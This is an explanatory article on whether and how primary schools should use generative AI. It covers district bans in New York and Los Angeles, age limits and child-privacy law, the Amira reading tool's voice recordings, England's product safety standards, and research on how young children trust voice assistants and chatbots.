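# Generative AI in primary schools: the arguments for and against, and the harms they cite

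## What a primary school decides when it considers generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request, after learning patterns from very large collections of human work. Its best-known products are chatbots, which converse in ordinary language. They include ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, and Google's Gemini. Other products make pictures or add features to the word processors and search engines that schools already had. Primary schools, called elementary schools in the United States, teach children from about age 5 to 11 or 12. Since ChatGPT's release, they have had to decide whether pupils that young should encounter generative AI in class, and on what terms.

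People who argue about generative AI in primary schools often have different uses in mind. In a sense, a teacher brings AI into the school both by drafting a worksheet with ChatGPT and by having a six-year-old use a chatbot. Knowing how companies make and run the software helps to show which objections apply to each use.

### How companies make and run a generative model

To build a generative AI model, a company first gathers an enormous quantity of web pages, books, articles, photographs and drawings, known as the training data. The copyright dispute begins here, since many of the people who made those works neither gave permission nor were paid. The dispute about discrimination also begins here, because the data may cover some languages and groups far more than others and may contain a good deal of prejudice. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, reports in its overview *Generative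 AI* that some freely available image models were trained partly on photographs of children from public social media accounts.

The company then trains a text model, which is a very large set of numbers, often billions, with a procedure for calculating with them. The company's computers feed the model a passage, have it predict the next word or piece of a word, compare the prediction with the real text, and adjust the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this an enormous number of times, which takes a lot of electricity. The trained model is very good at producing plausible text, which is often true, but a chatbot can give a seven-year-old a wrong answer worded as confidently as a right one.

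Companies then pay people to improve the model by labelling images, rating answers and sorting out material it should not produce. According to UNICEF, many of them are gig workers in developing countries, and their tasks include checking video clips for sexual content. The agency calls the jobs low-paid, stressful and unpredictable. The labour objection arises from this work. The ratings are also a second source of bias, because the company trains the model further towards whatever the raters preferred.

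Last, the company runs the model. When a child or teacher types a request, the school's device sends it over the internet to a data centre, where the model produces the answer. Each request uses electricity, and many data centres also use water for cooling. This step raises questions about pupils' privacy, because their words leave the school, and about learning and safety, which depend on the model's answer and what the child does with it.

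By the time a school considers a product, its maker has already collected the works, trained the model and paid the raters. Refusing the product denies the company the school's business but undoes none of this. The school can, however, directly decide who sends requests to the model, about what, and how often.

### Five things "introducing AI" can mean

The mildest form is teacher-facing use, in which staff use AI for planning, materials or administration and pupils don't use it. New York City, the largest school system in the United States, lets teachers use AI to get lesson-plan ideas and draft some documents, but not to grade work or decide on discipline, according to The Star's *In NYC classes, teachers can use AI to plan* (2026). For example, a teacher of seven-year-olds could ask a chatbot for ten subtraction problems about buses, throw out the bad ones and print the rest for the class.

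A teacher can also operate the software in front of the class. For example, she might put an image generator on the classroom screen, type in the pupils' suggestions for a dragon, and ask them how the picture differs from what they described. No child has an account or a device. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, which sets out the city's rules for 2026–27, forbids "student-facing" generative AI up to grade 8 (about age 14) but allows teachers to lead group lessons with computers and interactive boards. The rules leave open whether a lesson like the dragon one is allowed.

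Pupils may instead use the software themselves, either as an open chatbot, which answers almost any request, or as a restricted tool, which a developer has built for schools with limits on topics, functions or answers. *Exploring the Usage of Generative AI for Group Project-Based Offline Art Courses* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of both kinds in primary art lessons in China, with 132 pupils over eight sessions. The trial began with a class of 24 who shared one computer. For four sessions the pupils could use the image generator DALL-E through a general-purpose chat window, and in a fifth they also had GPT-4 Turbo, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. They got ideas and background information this way, but often could not word a request well enough to get what they wanted.

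The researchers then built AskArt, which runs on the same two products. It adds an introduction tied to the project, speech input, suggested follow-up questions, and a way to turn selected text from an answer into an image request. In two more classes, they randomly chose some groups to use AskArt, and those groups reported higher satisfaction than the others. Satisfaction is a weak measure here because children like computers and the other groups had none. The two teachers saw more engagement and worried about misuse.

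Schools already have products of both kinds. Amira Learning, a literacy tool, is restricted, while Gemini is open. Until August 2026, the Gemini feature in Google Classroom, Google's widely used platform for setting and collecting work, was on only for students aged 18 and over. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Google then opened it to pupils of every age in districts that already let them use the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, a related study tool. Pupils can use it to make flashcards and quizzes, get help with writing and maths, and generate images. Google's rivals are stricter. Microsoft's Copilot is unavailable to pupils under 13, and Anthropic bars minors from its Claude chatbot.

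The last form is teaching about AI without using it. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, David Banks, then chancellor of New York's schools, describes how in May 2023 he encouraged every school to join the Day of AI, an event with lesson materials from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Pupils would explore how AI had already affected their lives. A class of nine-year-olds could do that on paper, by listing where they came across AI in a week and discussing which of those things they would trust.

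### Embedded AI, which arrives without a decision

Schools also get generative AI that nobody there chose, because companies add it to software already in use. The main example is the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. Axios reported in *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) that in July 2026 parents and schools could switch off the separate Gemini chatbot but not these summaries. Google replied that parents could turn off Search entirely. A census by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews children's media and technology, found that 75% of American teenagers and "tweens" already used AI answers in search results.

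Google changed its approach that November. Deccan Chronicle's *Google To Turn Off its AI Tools For School Children By Default* (2026) reports that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Search will be off for school pupils' accounts until an administrator turns them on, beginning in the United States and then worldwide. The company plans the change for early 2027. McNeal (2026) explains in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* that a school that declines the AI will lose the search engine too. Google's vice president for education, Chris Phillips, said this is because "Search and AI are deeply integrated". A primary school that declines the AI will need another way for children to look things up.

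### Which objections reach which form

| Form | Do pupils' words leave the school? | Could it do a pupil's thinking? | Do the copyright, labour and environmental objections apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-facing use | Only if staff enter them | No | Yes |
| Teacher operates it before the class | Only if the teacher enters them | To some extent | Yes |
| Pupils use a restricted tool | Yes | Depends on the design | Yes |
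| Pupils use an open chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lessons about AI without using it | No | No | No |
| Embedded AI, such as search summaries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns differ most for teacher-facing use. Someone who mainly worries that children will let a machine write their stories has no reason to object to the worksheet about buses, but someone who thinks companies took artists' work without permission has as much reason to object to it as to Gemini. The same objection applies to AskArt, since restricted tools often run on general models. Some worries are about staff instead of pupils. Shameka Joyner, an elementary school principal in North Carolina, told Jiang that she did not want teachers to lose "their creativity, their professional judgment", and keeping pupils away from the software would not prevent that.

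### Who decides

Who makes these decisions varies by country and often within one. In some systems a national ministry sets the rules. In the United States, school districts, the local bodies that run public schools, make most of the decisions, and states increasingly require them to set policies on AI. News From The States reports that Ohio gave every district until 1 July to adopt an AI policy, and that a new law in Idaho also requires local policies. Utah's state board has made Gemini available to schools from 2026–27, but local agencies "maintain full discretion" over whether to adopt it, according to the Utah State Board of Education's *USBE adopts Gemini for Education to enhance student learning and teacher support*.

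Districts can leave the choice to teachers, as New York nearly did. A draft of March 2026 put almost all pupil use in a "yellow light" category, which let each teacher decide. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that parents objected so strongly that the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft had "missed the mark". Parents seldom have a formal veto. In New York they can take a concern to the principal, the school's leadership team or an elected council, but in practice they have had more effect by organising. Even a school board can be left out of the decision. When Los Angeles barred pupils from AI in September 2026, the news surprised board members as well as parents, according to The LA Local's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026).

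Companies also decide a good deal by choosing the default setting. In *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, Robbie Torney of the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, objects that Google's August change "defaults to adoption, rather than permission", and that several administrators learned of it only afterwards. Google points out that it announced the plan in a June blog post and that districts could switch the feature off at any time, but a small primary school without a technology specialist could easily have missed the post.

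### The bans of 2022–23, and the question's return

Some US school districts have already had to decide whether to block ChatGPT. Los Angeles blocked it on school networks and devices in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York followed in January. Seattle and Baltimore also blocked it, while Chicago and Philadelphia did not. The main fear was cheating. New York also cited the safety and accuracy of the content and said that quick answers do not build "critical-thinking and problem-solving skills", according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. Fairfax County in Virginia cited a federal law on protecting children online, according to Brookings' *Should schools ban or integrate generative AI in the classroom*.

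New York's block on ChatGPT was less strict than headlines suggested. ChatGPT was on the same restricted list as YouTube and Netflix, and schools could ask for access. In May 2023 Banks wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for pupils and teachers, and that the city would encourage staff to explore it. By August, Los Angeles was considering looser rules.

In September 2026 both districts closed the door again for a school year, New York to pupils up to about age 14 and Los Angeles to all of them. The worries had widened to pupils' data, their well-being and whether AI improves learning at all, and Merod (2026), in *A summer of AI bans in schools*, traces the push to local groups of parents, community members and teachers. The task had grown too. In 2023 a district could block one website. In 2026 New York had to switch off the generative parts of roughly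 38 classroom products, Amira among them, and drop any product whose AI would not come out, according to Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*

### The main reasons on each side

Supporters of generative AI in primary schools argue that it can explain a hard idea at a child's own pace and give children new ways to make stories, pictures and music. They say it can also make lessons accessible to pupils with disabilities and pupils still learning the language of the classroom. They also argue that a ban would be unfair. Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that richer families will teach their children to use AI whatever the schools do, so a ban falls on "the poor kids". Some children already use the technology (a survey for the Alan Turing Institute found that about a fifth of British 8-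 to 12-year-olds did), so some educators would rather they used it with a teacher nearby.

Opponents of generative AI in primary schools argue that young children learn by doing the work the software offers to do for them, and that using it takes time away from teachers, classmates and physical things. They worry about pupils' data and about small children who may mistake a chatbot for a person. *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) quotes, at second hand, the parent of a five-year-old "who still believes in the Tooth Fairy" and whose school wanted the child to interact with chatbots. Opponents also say that the answers can be wrong or biased, that the benefits at this age are unproven, and that schools should not test a product on children to find out whether it helps. Some would object even if it taught well, because of the artists whose work went into it, the people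 who labelled its data, and the electricity and water it uses.

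## Checking age limits, consent and pupils' data

A school can sometimes rule out a generative AI tool before weighing the arguments for and against it. The company's terms may exclude children of primary age, or the school may have no lawful way to give the company their data. Whether pupils can use a tool depends on the product and the type of account, and can change whenever the company rewrites its terms.

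### Minimum ages

Most of the main open chatbots do not allow primary pupils to sign up for themselves. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, for example, set a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, or older where a country sets a higher age for consent, and require anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission.

| Chatbot and account | Minimum age | Can a child under 13 use it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | 13 | No |
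| Gemini, personal account | 13 in most countries | Only on an account that a parent supervises |
| Gemini, school account | None | Yes, if the school or district turns it on |
| Copilot, school account | 13 | No |
| Claude | 18 | No |

Google has let younger children use Gemini since 2025, on accounts that a parent supervises through its Family Link software. The parent can turn Gemini off, and Google has said that it does not train its models on these children's conversations. Family Link is an arrangement between Google and a family, so it does not authorise a school to use Gemini in lessons. OpenAI's parental controls are for teenagers and do not allow an eight-year-old to use ChatGPT.

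A teacher who types the class's ideas for a dragon into ChatGPT meets the age limit because she is the user. If she lets a seven-year-old type, he becomes the user, and ChatGPT's terms exclude him. A restricted tool has its own age range, but the school should also ask the developer which general model, if any, the tool runs on, and whether that model's maker accepts data from children under 13.

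### Who consents for a young child

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a company to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information online from a child under 13. A recording of the child's voice counts as personal information. The law firm Tully Rinckey notes in *New Audit Reveals Lack of Student Data Privacy Oversight* that COPPA regulates technology companies, not schools. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, has long accepted a school's consent in place of the parent's, provided the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes.

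The commission amended the COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply. A company must now get separate consent before it passes a child's data to a third party, unless doing so is integral to the service, and the commission said that training AI is not integral. Companies may no longer keep children's data indefinitely. Personal information now explicitly includes voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice that software can use to recognise the speaker. The commission had also proposed writing schools' power to consent into the rule but left this out of the final version, so that power still rests on guidance.

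A district can adopt a product and parents may not hear of it until much later. Robbins (2026), in *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments*, quotes Sally DeRadke, a mother in Albuquerque who objected that a company had collected her child's biometric data "for a year without my knowledge or consent". On 1 December 2026, parents from eight states sued Google over a similar complaint. According to News 12's *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), they want a federal judge in Texas to order the company to remove Gemini from its education products. Google replied that it gives control over classroom technology to "schools and educators", a phrase that leaves out parents.

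Article 8 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the age at which a child can consent to an online service's use of their data. The age is 13 in the UK and 16 in the EU, though EU countries can lower it to as young as 13. Below that age, a parent must consent. But Article 8 applies only when the service relies on consent as its legal basis, and state schools usually rely on their public task of educating children instead. A state school in Leeds may therefore lawfully use an AI reading tutor without asking parents for consent. It must still show that it needs the data, tell parents what the company collects, and consider any objection they make.

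The EU's AI Act adds rules that depend on what the software does. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer pupils' emotions from their voices, faces or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a reading tutor may not try to detect boredom in a child's voice. The Act also classes some education software as high-risk, including systems that decide admissions, evaluate what pupils have learned or watch for cheating in tests. Suppliers of these systems must manage the risks, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. A chatbot that answers questions about volcanoes is not high-risk for that reason alone, but a tutor that scores a child's reading and uses the score to pick the next lesson probably is. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them,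 to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a school in the EU should check which date is in force when it buys.

### What happens to a six-year-old's recording

Amira, one of the products whose generative features New York had to switch off, is an example of how these rules apply in practice. It listens to a child read aloud, catches mistakes and gives feedback. Much of that is speech recognition, and its maker, Amira Learning, says it is not a chatbot, but any AI that a child talks to raises the same questions. Perez, in *Santa Fe schools pause state-required Amira reading software over privacy concerns*, reports that New Mexico has required pupils from about age 5 to 8 to take Amira's reading test three times a year since the 2025–26 school year.

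The school gives Amira Learning the child's name, school email address, class, grade and language, and sometimes a parent's email address. The software then records the child's voice, which stories she reads, where she taps and how she progresses. The company's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists these data and names the school as the party that consents.

Amira Learning holds the recordings and, according to its *Privacy & Security*, stores those of American pupils only in its "own hosting facilities" in Ohio. Its servers are with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, according to its privacy policy, so "own" presumably means space that the company rents and controls. It keeps the recordings for as long as the child uses Amira under the school's contract. It then deletes them or removes whatever identifies the child, usually within weeks or a few months, but does not commit to a deadline.

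Amira Learning promises in a leaflet for families that it never stores recordings with the child's identity attached. But its *Amira Data Privacy*, a sheet on the Idaho education department's website, tells parents that they can listen to their own child reading. Both can be true only if something, perhaps a code number, still connects the recording to the child. That link would make the recording personal data under the GDPR.

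Amira Learning trains its models on a subset of pupils' voice recordings, which it anonymises first and selects to represent different accents, ages and reading levels, according to its *Statement on the Security of Student Data AI*. It has a good reason to do this, because speech recognition trained on few six-year-olds with Spanish accents is likely to mark more of their correct reading wrong. The company trains its own models and says it sends no pupil's data to public AI platforms, so COPPA's new consent requirement for passing data to third parties does not seem to apply.

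In December 2025 Amira Learning still told schools that it used voice recordings "strictly for instructional purposes" and kept them for as long as each district directed. Since July 2026 it has said openly that it uses them to improve its AI models. A district that had read only the older sentence about recordings could reasonably have thought it was agreeing to a narrower use, although the older policy also let the company use pupils' information to improve its services.

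A parent who wants a recording deleted must ask the school, which can then ask the company. Deletion probably comes too late for any recording already used in training. Training has already changed the model, and if the anonymising worked, nobody can pick out one child's recordings from the training data.

Districts have got better terms by pushing for them. Santa Fe and Los Alamos paused Amira, an AI reading program, in summer 2026. Los Alamos superintendent Jennifer Guy wrote that families were asking where the recordings were kept, for how long, and who could access them, and that she could not fully answer. *LCPS says Amira recordings deleted as district questions assessment's future* (Willis, 2026) reports that Las Cruces then obtained written confirmation that earlier recordings had been deleted. *Amid parent backlash, APS keeps AI reading program with changes* (KUNM, 2026) reports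 that Albuquerque kept Amira but cut back voice recording and deleted more data.

Pausing Amira would disrupt dyslexia screening, because it is also the test New Mexico requires for that. Casap argues in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* that blanket bans could deprive children of early help with reading. That is a serious objection to dropping the test, but a weaker one to dropping the recordings. Los Alamos switched to DIBELS, a reading assessment that a teacher gives in person. It takes more of the teacher's time but doesn't send recordings of children's voices outside the classroom.

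### What New York's law makes a contract say

New York State goes further than COPPA. Under its Education Law 2-d, a company that receives identifiable pupil data may not sell it or use it for commercial purposes, which the state's regulations define to include developing or improving products for students. The contract must state the purposes for which the company will use the data, how its subcontractors will protect it, and where and how securely it will be stored. It must also state when the agreement ends, what happens to the data then, and how a parent can challenge an error.

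NYC-DSA Tech Action's *Moratorium on Generative AI in NYC Public Schools*, a letter from campaigners, argues that most educational AI breaks this law because the companies use pupils' data to improve their products. Its main example is Amira. Amira Learning says it complies with the law, and if its training data is truly anonymous, the ban on commercial use no longer covers that data.

The dispute is about whether a child can be identified from a voice recording with no name attached. New York's law takes its definition of identifiable information from the federal law on student records, which includes any biometric record that "can be used" to recognise a person automatically. Amira Learning says it makes no voiceprints, and New Mexico's education department says the recordings are not voiceprints, according to Willis (2026), in *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training*.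 Even if both statements are true, they don't settle the dispute, because anyone with a clear recording of a voice can make a voiceprint from it. The campaigners' case looks stronger for the original recordings than for the anonymised copies. But the company has to process the originals to make the copies, and it does so to improve a product.

New Mexico is drafting a more permissive rule that would allow some AI training and exempt existing contracts. The exemption would matter a good deal because the state has already required one product in its schools.

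Under New York's parents' bill of rights, parents should complain first to the school and can then go to the state's chief privacy officer (New York State Education Department, 2025). In September 2024 the state's education department announced that it had collected $120,000 from rSchoolToday and $167,000 from Raptor Technologies for violating privacy protections (New York State Education Department, 2024). Parents can also read what vendors have told New York City about their data practices, although the NYC Department of Education warns that being listed on that page does not mean a vendor is approved.

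### What New York City's review checks and misses

New York City Public Schools must approve any tool before a school uses it with pupils, through a review called the Enterprise Request Management Application (ERMA). Reviewers confirm that the vendor has signed the agreement required by Education Law 2-d, has explained what data it collects, and meets recognised security standards. The school system acknowledges that ERMA does not yet cover algorithmic bias, the effect on equity or whether pupils learn from the product, and promises to build the capacity to check these.

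A head teacher who sees that a tool has passed ERMA learns something about how it handles data, but not whether it will help a six-year-old to read. In December 2024, the city's financial watchdog urged the schools to withdraw a $1.9 million proposal for Amira. It called the plan "premature" because the department had neither studied the tool's effects nor written guidelines, according to Route Fifty's *Financial watchdog urges NYC schools to withdraw $1.9 million proposal* (2024). A consultant for the supplier said that 46,000 pupils in 162 of the city's schools had already used it.

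Even on privacy, a reviewer who relies on the vendor's documents learns only what the vendor has promised. The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten educational technology platforms, made this point in written evidence to the UK Parliament. It wants independent auditors to test how the systems behave in use.

### England's product safety standards

*Generative AI: product safety standards* (2026), from England's Department for Education, contains a much broader list of checks than ERMA's. The standards are guidance, mainly for developers and suppliers, and so far nobody has to meet them. The department first published them in January 2025, and in January 2026 it added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

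The department expects suppliers to assess privacy risks throughout a product's life and to explain, in language children can follow, what data they collect. It says suppliers should not use personal data for commercial purposes, including training models, without a lawful basis, but that basis need not be consent. The department cites the data regulator's view that "legitimate interest", which requires no parental permission, is the likely basis when children use generative AI. The copyright rule is stricter. A supplier needs a parent's permission to train on a story a child wrote, but may not need it to train on a recording of the child reading someone else's story.

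The sections added in 2026 deal with matters that ERMA leaves out:

- Products should give hints before answers, show a full solution only after the child has made a genuine attempt, and report to teachers when pupils hand their thinking over to the software.
- They should avoid "I think" and similar phrases, and avoid names or characters that suggest a person, except in short, clearly framed role play.
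- They should enforce time limits that a child cannot bypass.
- They should detect signs of distress and alert the school's safeguarding lead.
- They should not flatter pupils or pressure them to keep going.

Amira would have trouble meeting the second of these because its tutor is a cartoon character with a woman's name. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools already in schools fall short of the new expectations.

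To meet the standards, a product would also have to collect more data about each child. It has to log requests and answers, time each session and detect when a pupil talks about feelings or family, while storing as little as it can. A school may well accept that for an open chatbot, where the danger is greater, but find it excessive for a phonics exercise. Suppliers who also sell in the EU would have to be careful about how they detect distress, because the AI Act bans inferring emotion from a child's voice but not from typed words, and its safety exception is narrow.

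The standards also largely leave schools to deal with embedded AI themselves. In April 2026 an MP asked whether schools and parents would have to consent before AI features in Google's school software reached primary pupils. The minister answered that schools should weigh the benefits and risks of any pupil use, and pointed to the standards (Bailey, 2026, *Primary Education*).

The government now plans to back them with a certification scheme. Lucas's *Ed tech certification scheme* (2026) reports that the government opened a consultation in November 2026, and that it would run the scheme itself and might make it compulsory if too few companies joined. The plan followed a report by the data regulator, which found recurring failures to comply with the law among educational technology companies. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that the proposals cover AI tutors, platforms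 for pupils with special needs, and the systems that hold schools' records. Until certificates exist, English primary schools have to put the department's questions to each supplier and judge the replies themselves.

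## Judging whether young children are ready

A district can lawfully give a six-year-old a Gemini account even if she can't use it well. Arguments about whether children are "ready" for AI are often hard to settle because the word covers several abilities. A teacher can check five of them separately: putting a request into words, reading the answer, doubting it enough to catch a mistake, knowing that the system isn't a person, and stopping to think before asking. Children develop these at different ages, and many adults still have trouble stopping to think before they ask.

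Psychologists have long studied which people, robots and smart speakers (devices such as Amazon's Alexa that answer spoken questions) young children trust, but studies of chatbots are few and recent. *Reckoning With AI in Primary and Secondary School Education* (Spichak, 2026) quotes Mary Burns, who co-wrote a Brookings report on AI in education, calling what researchers know so far "probably more cautionary than reassuring".

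### Asking and reading

Five-year-olds can ask questions out loud. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which preschoolers asked more than 76 information-seeking questions an hour. In another study it reviews, researchers gave smart speakers to 18 families with children aged 5 and 6, and about a quarter of the children's questions were about science and technology. Children also reword a question when the device gets it wrong.

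Asking for a picture or a story is harder, because the child has to imagine the result and describe it. The Chinese art pupils who used DALL-E often failed to do this. An eight-year-old can usually type a sentence, though slowly, and an 11-year-old can add details and conditions, but there is little direct evidence on how well children of each age instruct a chatbot.

Most five-year-olds are still learning which letters make which sounds, so they can't read a chatbot's answer. Most eight-year-olds can manage a short story but would struggle with five paragraphs written for an adult. Many 11-year-olds could read those paragraphs and still miss the point. A chatbot that speaks avoids the reading problem, but a child can't look back over a sentence she has heard, and a friendly voice probably makes it harder to remember that she isn't talking to a person.

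### Doubting the answer

Haber and colleagues ran two experiments on whom children aged 4 to 6 believe. In the first, 143 children on a video call saw photographs of the voice assistant they knew best (Alexa, Siri or Google Home) and of "a child just like you". For each of five science topics, such as how fish breathe underwater, the experimenter asked the child which of the two they would rather ask, then read out an explanation from each.

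The real explanation was that fish take in water through their gills and oxygen passes into their blood. The circular one, that fish breathe under the water and don't live on land, only restated the question. For half the children the assistant always gave the real explanation, and for the other half the peer did. Children chose the assistant significantly more often than chance, both to ask and to believe. They also tended to rate its circular explanations as good.

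The second experiment replaced the peer with "a teacher who teaches in your school" and tested 167 children. Children still favoured the assistant overall. They sided with the teacher more often when the teacher had the real explanation, and six-year-olds favoured the teacher more than four-year-olds did. But even when the teacher had given all the real explanations, the children split about evenly on which of the two was better at answering science questions.

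The paper concludes that children seem to ignore the quality of what a voice assistant tells them. That is slightly too strong, because in the second experiment the children who mostly believed the assistant were more often those who had heard it give real explanations. The comparison also favoured the assistant, because the child knew it better than the peer or teacher, who was a stranger. The poor explanations were circular, not false, so these experiments don't show whether a six-year-old would catch a wrong answer. It is reasonable for a child to trust Alexa over another five-year-old on a question about gills, but it is worrying that children still rated the assistant highly when it had explained nothing.

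Other studies that Haber and colleagues review suggest that young children trust a machine less when they see it fail. Three-year-olds, for instance, preferred to learn from a robot that had been accurate. Age alone doesn't make children more sceptical, though. Children aged 7 and 8 were more likely than those aged 4 and 5 to take a factual question to a voice assistant instead of a person.

Children can recognise AI's mistakes under the right conditions. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center (2025), an American research group on children's media, describes AI Puzzlers, a game that researchers designed with children. Players look at pairs of "before" and "after" grids, work out the rule that turns one into the other, and apply it to a new grid. These puzzles were hard for generative AI at the time. Children aged 6 to 12 approached them with confidence, and began to shift from thinking "AI can do anything"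 to seeing what it does well and what it gets wrong.

This account comes from the game's own designers. Newer models solve many more such puzzles, so a teacher who copied the idea would need new ones that current models still get wrong. But the account suggests that the children could doubt the AI's answer because they could work out the right one themselves. A child who asks why volcanoes erupt usually doesn't know, so she has nothing to compare the answer with.

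Spotting errors remains hard after primary school. In *Trust issues*, a study of adolescents' trust in online sources, participants looked for the errors on an inaccurate website. Among the younger adolescents who saw errors of meaning, 45% to 60% found none, depending on the condition. When the errors were typing mistakes, about 24% found none. Chatbots seldom misspell anything, so their wrong answers usually lack the kind of error these pupils noticed most easily.

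Older primary children may treat a confident tone as a sign that a chatbot can be trusted. For *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers had children and teenagers build chatbots and then interviewed them about what makes one trustworthy. Those aged 8 to 13 set their chatbots to be more confident and stressed social qualities. Those aged 14 to 18 set theirs to be more transparent, and trusted a chatbot only if it admitted its limits. Middle school pupils, who are just past primary age, trusted their chatbots more than the designs deserved by the researchers' rubric. But pupils aged 10 to 13 already took some care over their designs, making chatbots for schoolwork more formal and transparent than chatbots for hobbies.

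### Knowing that it isn't a person

Some children under about six believe that a smart speaker has thoughts and feelings. In a study described in Education Week's *What Is Age-Appropriate Use of AI?* (2024), researchers asked children aged 3 to 6 about the speakers in their homes. Some drew a face inside the device, and some thought it had a memory because it remembered their age. Pupils up to about age 8 are more likely than older ones to see human qualities in such devices, though children's wish for company doesn't necessarily fade with age.

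Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) tested this with 287 American children aged 6 to 9 in the three studies of *The Minds That Matter*. In the first, 95 children saw pictures of four robots that differed only in colour. The researchers said that one could understand and remember things, one could feel happiness, sadness or love, one could get hungry or feel pain, and the fourth could do none of the things a child can do. The children then rated each robot from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot") on four questions, including how much they would like to be its friend.

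The robot without any abilities averaged 1.19 on friendship, and the robot with feelings averaged 2.38. The researchers found no effect of age on this answer, with nine-year-olds about as keen as six-year-olds. Children were also more willing to learn from a robot with any kind of mind, even if it could feel hungry, which has no bearing on what it knows. Only children aged about 8 and older clearly preferred to learn from the robot that could think over the one that could feel hungry.

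A second group of 96 children heard clearer descriptions and had to pass comprehension checks. In the last study, children had to choose which robot to trust, and they chose the thinking robot over the feeling one on factual matters but not on social ones. Based on all three studies, the paper places the start of these distinctions between ages 7 and 8.

The researchers told the children what each robot could do, so the studies don't measure what children assume about a machine on their own. They do show that a few sentences of description can strongly affect a child, and a chatbot that says "I'm so happy you asked!" describes itself in much the same way. This is a good reason for England's standards to discourage products from talking like people.

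By 11, most children probably know that a chatbot isn't human, and the risk shifts to what they tell it. Common Sense Media's *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026), based on a survey of more than a thousand American 9- to 17-year-olds, found that some of them confided in AI. Citing research by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) similarly reports that a child may begin with a homework question and end up telling the chatbot about a problem with a friend.

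### Thinking before asking

This ability depends on self-control and metacognition (noticing what you do and don't know), both of which are immature at age 5. Common Sense Media's *Tech in Your Classroom* (2026) describes attention and self-regulation as "actively forming" between 5 and 8. An 8-year-old can usually try a sum first if a teacher tells her to. An 11-year-old can remember to do it unprompted, but may well not bother if a chatbot is open.

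Burns worries about cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do mental work that the learner would otherwise do. Some children she interviewed said they didn't want to read a book when AI could summarise it. Adults generally offload things they once learned to do, but these children, in Burns's phrase, are offloading skills "before they've even onloaded" them. Her interviews can't show how common the habit is. For ages 10 to 14, a Brookings tip sheet (2026) suggests that parents watch for a child who explains an answer with "because that's what the AI said", since the child may have skipped the reasoning.

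Brookings (2026) advises in a tip sheet, much as England's standards do, that educational AI should make children attempt an answer and explain their reasoning before moving on. This prompts young children to pause, which they seldom do on their own, although they can type nonsense to get past it.

### The case for waiting

Judy Robertson, professor of digital learning at the University of Edinburgh, told Scottish independent school leaders in May 2025 that generative AI only predicts text and has no concepts of its own (Tes, *Keep AI away from early years, says digital learning expert*, 2025). She said such a tool "doesn't really have a place in assessing or teaching children's conceptual understanding". She argued that a human should do that teaching because children build their first network of big ideas in primary school, and later learning depends on it.

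Part of her case is out of date. She said that the best models produced paragraphs without mistakes only 35% of the time, and that generative AI was "rubbish at maths" and couldn't count. Current models are far more accurate and can easily do primary arithmetic. This weakens the argument from error, but errors still matter because a teacher has little reason to keep checking a chatbot that is wrong once in several hundred answers.

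The claim about concepts is also open to question, because a textbook has no concepts either, and people still accept it as a way to teach them. Robertson could fairly reply that a person with concepts wrote the textbook and that a teacher can read it before the class does, whereas a chatbot writes each child a new answer that no adult has seen. But then the problem is that nobody has checked the answer, and it hardly matters whether the model understands anything. The argument is stronger for assessment. If a child says that heavy things fall faster, someone needs to find out why she thinks so, which may mean asking her to draw, dropping a shoe or waiting while she thinks, and a chatbot has only her words to go on.

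I think the experiments do support a narrower point, that a child meeting an idea for the first time is the person least able to notice a bad explanation of it.

Another reason to wait is that young children learn by doing and talking. Common Sense Media's guide says that children of 5 to 8 are in their fastest period of vocabulary growth, that they build language through conversation with adults and classmates, and that tracing a letter on a screen isn't the same practice as holding a pencil. Lauren Girouard, a researcher at Harvard and the University of Michigan, told PBS News' *Helpful or harmful?* (2026) that children can already learn information from technology by preschool age. These claims are compatible, and how much a child loses by using a chatbot depends on what she would otherwise be doing. She loses little if it replaces a worksheet for ten minutes a week, but could lose a good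 deal if it replaces talk for half an hour a day.

Attachment is harder to measure. Today's Parent describes an Ohio father who gave his four-year-old his phone, with ChatGPT in voice mode, so that the boy could talk about Thomas the Tank Engine. Two hours later, the boy was still chatting. Ying Xu, a professor of education at Harvard, worries that children who think AI has a will of its own may feel that it chooses to talk to them. One case proves very little, and children love teddy bears without harm, but a chatbot answers them and doesn't run out of things to say.

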